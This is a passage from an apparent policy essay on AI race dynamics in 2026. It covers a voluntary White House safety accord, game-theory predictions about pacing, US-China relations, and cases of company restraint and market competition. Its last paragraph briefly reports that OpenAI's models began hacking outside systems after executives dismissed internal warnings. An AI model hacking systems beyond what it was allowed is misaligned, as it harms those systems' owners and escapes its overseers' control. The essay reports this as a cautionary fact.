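The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, contains no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, OpenAI launched a large set of products aimed at making AI more independent, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of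 accelerating ambition* (2026).

#### Gan's prediction

Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race. It does not change the racing hurdle, so each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail too, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Even a law that made the four layers compulsory would leave each company free to choose its speed. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies put more effort into safety, though Gan's model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

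Testing the prediction requires knowing what share of its computing power each company uses to make models more capable, before and after September 2026. Embedded evaluators could collect those figures. If the share fell among the signatories but not among companies that did not sign, such as Amazon and Moonshot, that would count against Gan. If it stayed the same, the prediction would hold, but the explanation might still be wrong, since anyone who thinks unenforced promises have no effect would have predicted the same thing. Release dates are a poor substitute because AI now speeds up research, so models could arrive faster even at a company that had cut that share.

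Anthropic's training delay isn't a clear counterexample, because the accord didn't require it and Amodei had called for slower progress before signing. A test also requires people to agree on what counts as slowing down. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, so its supporters can claim benefits that might never appear.

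#### Washington and Beijing

An agreement among American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones, and neither government showed much interest that autumn in jointly limiting the pace of AI development. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports that Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. China called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Trump met Xi Jinping in September, and Amodei welcomed the White House's subsequent steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But by early October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

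Each government could learn about an accident through a hotline, but not whether the other side had sped up, which is what the agreements in the formal models depend on knowing. Still, if the incidents on both sides were frightening enough, each government might come to believe that the other was worried too, which is the belief missing in a stag hunt.

### Who paid for restraint

Three other cases from 2026 involve different kinds of restraint: a government order, a company's own choice and a request.

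On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* covers the episode. Anthropic and its customers bore the cost, and there is no sign that anyone compensated them. The loss is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts because nearly all of the interruption fell in the second quarter, when revenue grew by about 144% over the previous quarter, based on figures in Fortune's November 2026 report *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*.

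OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, so it was not completely free to compete for Anthropic's customers. A government can restrict several rivals in this way, which no single company can do. But these measures restricted what the companies could sell, and probably did much less to slow the research behind the next model.

Moonshot, a Chinese lab, limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. The loss fell on Moonshot and any users who wanted the skill for legitimate security work, and again there is no sign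 of compensation.

It doesn't seem to have lost its position. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on an index cited in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Rivals kept releasing models. The case suggests that a company can give up a skill without losing its position when most customers pay for other skills. It is weaker evidence that a company can safely slow down, because a model with one weaker skill can still be released on time.

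In December, the US National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

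The request went to two close rivals at once, so neither would have had to worry about the other, though both would still have had to worry about everyone else. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Restricting access protects the public from some misuse while letting the companies keep working, so they give up far less than they would by stopping. No payment appears in the public accounts of this case either. By 5 December it was too early to see how other labs would respond.

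So none of the three cases involved side payments, although they look useful in theory. Perhaps nobody needed them, because the restraint was brief, was compulsory or required little sacrifice. The cases therefore provide little evidence about what payments would secure a long delay that required a large sacrifice.

### Whether the winner has taken all

So far, no company has won the whole AI market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models among the strongest available, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. Coming second is also still profitable. According to The Rundown AI's December 2026 report *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, Amazon's downloadable model Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

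Revenue is also divided between companies. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter but still made an operating loss.

Company valuations are harder to interpret. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's prospectus, by Basu's account, described a path to more than $2 trillion. Investors might pay such prices because they expect both companies to prosper, or because they expect a single winner to gain several trillion dollars and think each company has a fair chance of being that winner.

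If the division lasted, restraint should be much easier than in a pure winner-take-all race. In the basic game, letting the loser keep 30% of the prize removed most of the temptation to race. Yet the companies have kept moving fast while their leaders warn of catastrophe. The leaders may think a disaster is less likely or less harmful than their warnings suggest, or they may distrust one another. They may also expect the next prize to be harder to share.

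#### How a small lead could become decisive

A serious argument supports that last expectation. As AI takes over more of the research, progress speeds up, and the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the second half of the progress comes in the last three of the 18 months, so a lab three months behind would have made only half the progress when the leader finished.

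A follower that is halfway when the leader finishes has not yet lost, since it would arrive three months later if nothing stopped it. The leader would have to use those months to gain a permanent advantage, such as military superiority or control of the chip supply, and the follower might steal the leader's system in the meantime. Under Gan's own contest formula, a lab that finishes three months before two rivals has less than a 40% chance of winning the prize, though nobody has measured how sensitive the real contest is to such a lead.

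Public rankings may also hide the true gaps, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Today's market is good evidence that the race has not been winner-take-all so far, but it offers little evidence about a stage that nobody has reached. The waiting period Anthropic adopted is aimed at this stage. If every leading company followed a longer version, a small lead would grow more slowly, and companies would have less reason to race for it.

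### No developer without rivals

None of these cases can show how fast AI would have advanced without rivalry, because every leading developer has close rivals. Gan's figures for labs that don't compete for a prize come from a calculation, and there is no real example to compare them with.

Comparing a company with itself over time doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic slowed down after a run of hacking incidents, soon after its stock-market debut and shortly before a change in the balance of power in Washington. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, which a company with no competitors might also have wanted to do. Rivalry also doesn't always push companies to move faster. If staff and customers can leave for a more careful company, as Amodei believes, a monopolist might have less reason to be careful.

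The public record also overrepresents delays, because companies announce them but rarely disclose that they considered one and decided against it. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. They may have done so because Anthropic and Google were close behind, but executives in industries with little competition have ignored warnings too.
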